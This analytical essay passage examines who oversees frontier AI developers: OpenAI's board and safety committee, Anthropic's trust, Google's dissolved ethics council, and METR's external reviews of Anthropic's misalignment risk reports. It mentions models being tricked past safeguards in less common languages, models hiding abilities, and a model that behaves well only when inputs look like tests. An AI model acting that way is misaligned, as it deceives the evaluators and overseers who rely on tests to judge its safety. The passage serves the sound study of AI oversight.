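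Outside review can widen the choice of tests without changing who runs them. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024) reports the advice that academics and civil society groups gave the institute's leaders in September 2024. The participants wanted social scientists as well as engineers to help define the tests. They gave the example of a model that misreads the nuances of a less common language, which may make it easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards in that language. A team of English-speaking engineers could miss this problem. People with different backgrounds would bring knowledge that improves the test, even for someone who cares only about weapons.

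The participants also wanted the institute to cover harms from AI systems already in use, such as failures in the water supply. Some of their requests are again about priorities, and the institute's leaders could reject those and still hire the linguist.

### What a small pool costs

Christiano has had a role at most of the bodies in this section. He and Yoshua Bengio advised the task force that became the British institute. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left to join the American institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The center's testing team became METR, which assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic.

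Others in the field have similar links. In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei wrote a paper on supervising AI through debate. Irving became chief scientist of the British institute, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, co-founded Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors. Funding overlaps too. Speaking at FAR.AI, a research group, Reich guessed that his hosts had money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, and called that "a good bet" at any such organization.

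Such links may make these people's errors correlate. Would bringing in people from outside that circle cost too much skill?

The formula for correlated errors gives a rough estimate of how much outsiders could help. Suppose five evaluators from one school of thought each estimate a risk. Each person's error has a variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.6, so the variance of their average is 0.68. Now replace two of them with equally skilled outsiders whose errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with everyone else's, including each other's. The variance falls to about 0.51. Less skilled outsiders would still make the average more accurate as long as each one's error variance was below about 2, twice that of the people they replaced.

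The correlations are invented, and the calculation applies only when a group averages its estimates. It doesn't cover getting a model to show its full abilities. A tester who doesn't know how to do this will record that the model can't build a weapon when it can, and if that was the only test, no colleague's estimate will cancel the mistake. An institute with a tiny staff can therefore justify hiring test builders for skill alone. It is much harder to justify letting the same few people decide which tests to build and what the results mean, because sociologists, security officials and skeptical computer scientists can all contribute to those decisions.

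### Google's council of eight

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a new advisory council on the ethics of its technology, through which it tried to bring together varied viewpoints. The council's eight outside members included a behavioral economist, a philosopher, a mathematician, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

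Within days, more than 2,000 Google employees had signed a petition to remove James over her views on transgender people and immigrants. They argued that Google was using the language of diversity to give power to someone who opposed the rights of people AI might harm. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met, and said the council couldn't function as intended in the current environment.

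The council is weak evidence about diversity of belief, because the dispute was over James's politics and Google chose none of the eight members for their views on how dangerous AI is. The council also never gave any advice, so no one can say how well it would have advised Google.

The Google case does show that a body needs some agreement about who may sit on it before its members can disagree usefully. The Wikipedia editors who wrote good articles with their political opponents worked under rules that both sides already accepted. Google had not published criteria that could explain why a critic of transgender rights belonged on the council, and its employees, who would have to live with the advice, had no part in choosing the members. Google could have announced the criteria before it named the members.

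### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board did have power, but its members were divided. By late 2023, three directors had left in the past year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. On November 17, four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive and from the board: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Greg Brockman, the sixth director, lost his position as chair and resigned from the company.

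Many people took this for a dispute between directors who feared AI and directors who wanted to build it faster, and the directors did differ over safety. A month earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. Sutskever had recently begun to lead a team on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

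The documents, however, are mostly about trust. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024, a law firm hired to investigate concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to other directors in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

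Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that doubts what its chief executive tells it cannot judge how safe a model is, whether or not its members fear AI. Differing preferences can also lead members of a committee to doubt what other members tell them.

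No one has published the six directors' estimates of AI risk, so we cannot tell how far they differed. The four who voted together are not known to have shared an estimate either. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a board with mixed beliefs decides better, though it is better evidence on how much power a formal majority gives a board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Sutskever signed it too. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

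### A worried member on the safety committee

OpenAI now assigns these questions to a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when the company set it up in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it can halt a model's release until it is satisfied with the safeguards.

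Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Press coverage included Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs without a precise model behind them. Members of oversight bodies rarely publish such estimates.

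By mid-November he seemed more worried, though his estimate may not have changed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that things looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". An estimate of 4% would also fit that description, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his remark is not evidence of what Kolter or the other members think.

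Christiano's presence may improve the committee's decisions. In the hidden-profile experiments, a single sincere dissenter helped a great deal, and Christiano is plainly sincere. He also knows the subject, unlike most critics of a company's plans. But a dissenter can affect only the decisions that come to the committee, and its clearest power is over releases. Christiano fears a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve their successors inside a company, and he thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. Even with ten members like Christiano, the committee could have little say over the stage he worries about most.

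His first months may provide a test. He told his interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, and admitted that his view was not widely held. Outsiders do not currently see how the committee's members vote. If OpenAI published the committee's reasons for each major release, including any dissent, they could see whether he had persuaded anyone.

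### Anthropic's trust

Outsiders have a less direct role in decisions at Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the directors, at first one of five and later a majority, but the trust does not review models. Under the rules that Anthropic published in 2023, five trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company.

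By early 2026 the trustees included Neil Buddy Shah, who has run a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. The directors they have elected include Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors.

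This appointment rule makes it hard for the company's managers to pack the board, because people with no shares choose the directors. But the trustees pick their own successors, so the rule does not prevent them from being like-minded. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends partly on shareholders leaving those rules alone.

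The trustees have chosen directors from a wider range of professions than a laboratory's staff, but one can infer almost nothing from these choices about the directors' views on AI risk. The trust has never published what its trustees or directors think. The range of views could also narrow when trustees are selected or when they select directors. For example, trustees with differing views might compromise on directors whom none of them finds objectionable, and these may be people with no strong view about AI.

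### Reviewers outside the room

A company can also keep its board as it is and ask separate groups to check its conclusions. Outside reviewers form their judgments before anyone can persuade them otherwise, and they don't have to agree on a text with the people they review, so their disagreements can still appear in print.

Anthropic's safety staff rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low in the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The staff argue that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the first two claims were wrong. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which can hardly count as independent.

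In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

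Two groups that agree one model is low-risk, but for different reasons, can disagree sharply about the next model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has harmful goals | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.02% |
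| Risk if the next model is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 10% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives a risk of 0.02% for both the company and the reviewer, so they would vote the same way on whether the current model is safe. Once models are capable enough to cause the harm, however, the reviewer's estimate of the risk is fifty times the company's. A government would need to read their reasons as well as their verdicts to see this and know that it should check the safeguards before the next model arrives.

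METR has also disagreed with Anthropic more directly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR's reviewers expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and they published both their original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk from July's models was low, but disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which METR considered plausible.

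### Who controls what reviewers publish

A reviewer's dissent is useful to outsiders only if they can read it. The terms have changed quickly.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced October 15 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions, and METR can disclose that it did |
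| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 16 | On site, within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The October review came out after Anthropic announced the new access, but its authors had started work under the older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Removing the right of veto was still an improvement, because a reviewer who wants to publish may choose milder words in advance even if nobody uses the veto.

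Under the new terms, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In a French article on the announcement, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Boero stressed that the company would be unable to silence them.

The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, including an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could report these redactions and list the kinds of evidence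 it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who can't see such evidence have to rely on the judgment of the few people who can. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that it is too early to speak of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety as an accountant audits a company's books, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She wants companies to make the evidence itself public.

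In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) goes further and denies that METR is independent. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same building as some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges is right about the authority, and no redaction rule changes that. METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic's report is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though it doesn't show what METR would have written without them.

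Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Two evaluators could satisfy those rules, which address financial interests, and still make the same mistake because they learned in the same place how to test models.

OpenAI's arrangement offers more protection against that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose methods differ. Apollo and METR mostly test how models behave, while Goodfire and Transluce try to work out what happens inside them. If a model had learned to behave well whenever its inputs looked like a test, it might pass Apollo's and METR's tests but be caught by Goodfire or Transluce. However, Goodfire has a financial tie to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which invested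 in it in 2025.

Different methods help most when they are applied to the same question. If OpenAI gives each group a separate scope, four reviews may provide only one opinion on each of four subjects. A company could instead pick its hardest question and have two groups answer it from the same confidential evidence, without seeing each other's drafts. Both could publish a probability even if the company redacted all the supporting material, and a wide gap would show readers how much the answer depended on which group was asked. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic, might be a suitable second group for that company. Its business is sharing AI models openly, so its staff may well start from different beliefs about the danger than METR's do.
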